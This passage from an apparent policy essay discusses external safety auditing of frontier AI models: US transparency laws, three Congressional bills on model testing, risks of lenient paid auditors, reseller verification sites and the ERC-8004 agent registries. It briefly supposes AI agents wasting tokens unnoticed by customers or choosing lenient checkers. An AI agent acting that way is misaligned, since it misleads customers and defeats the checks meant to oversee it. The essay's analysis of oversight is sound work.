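Customers are even less able to check a developer's claim that its model is safe. A year without an accident may mean the developer tested the model well or was lucky. Much of the harm from an unsafe model could also fall on people who never bought it, so customers have less reason to choose a careful developer.

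In late 2026, outside scrutiny of the most advanced models in the US still depends heavily on the developers' consent. Consumer Reports, Public Citizen and other groups complained in a September letter, published by the advocacy group ARI (2026), that companies decide how much to disclose when transparency is voluntary. They asked the Senate to require independent audits. California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

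*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the White House has given the leading developers until December 31, 2026 to hire external safety auditors. If each developer chooses and pays its own auditor, the auditors will have the same reason to be lenient as those hired by polluting plants in Gujarat.

Three bills before Congress would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models, but they differ on who would do the testing.

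| Bill | Who would test the models | Conditions for release |
|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Government evaluators inside AI companies | Models must meet government safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Independent verification organisations | The government must approve each advanced model |
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Independent verification organisations | No binding federal safety standards |

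The SAFE AI Act would do the most to separate evaluators from the companies they evaluate. The evaluators would work for the government and test models before developers used them internally and again before release. The bill would also make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties, a harm that customers have no reason to punish. But most of its measures would not take effect for 18 months.

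Under the other two bills, much would depend on who chose and paid the verification organisations. If developers could choose, competition might reward the most lenient organisations, as it did among vehicle inspectors in California. Random assignment and repeat tests, as in Gujarat, could reduce this risk. A developer can keep an exact copy of a model for repeat tests.

The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) warns that a government testing requirement would be only as strong as the capacity to keep up with new models at CAISI, the Commerce Department's centre for AI testing. It adds that because there are only about five leading developers, government assessments could be faster and more independent than those from a private testing industry built from scratch.

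### Public records for AI services and agents

Some resellers now display badges saying that their models have passed verification, and several websites test resellers and publish the results. These provide a kind of public record, but Wu and colleagues found that the sites they reviewed did not publish the error rates needed to interpret their scores. The results can also go out of date quickly. When Wu and colleagues repeated their own tests 11 to 18 days later, 7 of the 35 combinations of reseller and model had gained or lost a warning, though some of these changes were probably due to chance.

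ERC-8004, a standard proposed in 2025 for the Ethereum blockchain, would create three public registries for AI agents. The first would identify each agent, the second would collect feedback from its customers, and the third would record the results of independent checks. Checkers might repeat the agent's work or use trusted hardware to confirm which software it ran.

Like other ratings, those in the feedback registry would cover only what customers notice. A customer can tell that an agent failed to book a flight, but not that it used twice as many tokens as it needed. The registry of checks could cover some of what customers miss, unless the agent chooses and pays a lenient checker.

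The closest evidence that such a combination works comes from the simulated market in which guarantees reduced fraud further than public ratings alone. Buyers in that market, however, could settle any dispute with a cheap and conclusive check. Registries for real agents would also have to make new identities hard to obtain, or an agent with a bad record could register again under another name, as an anonymous reseller can close and reopen.
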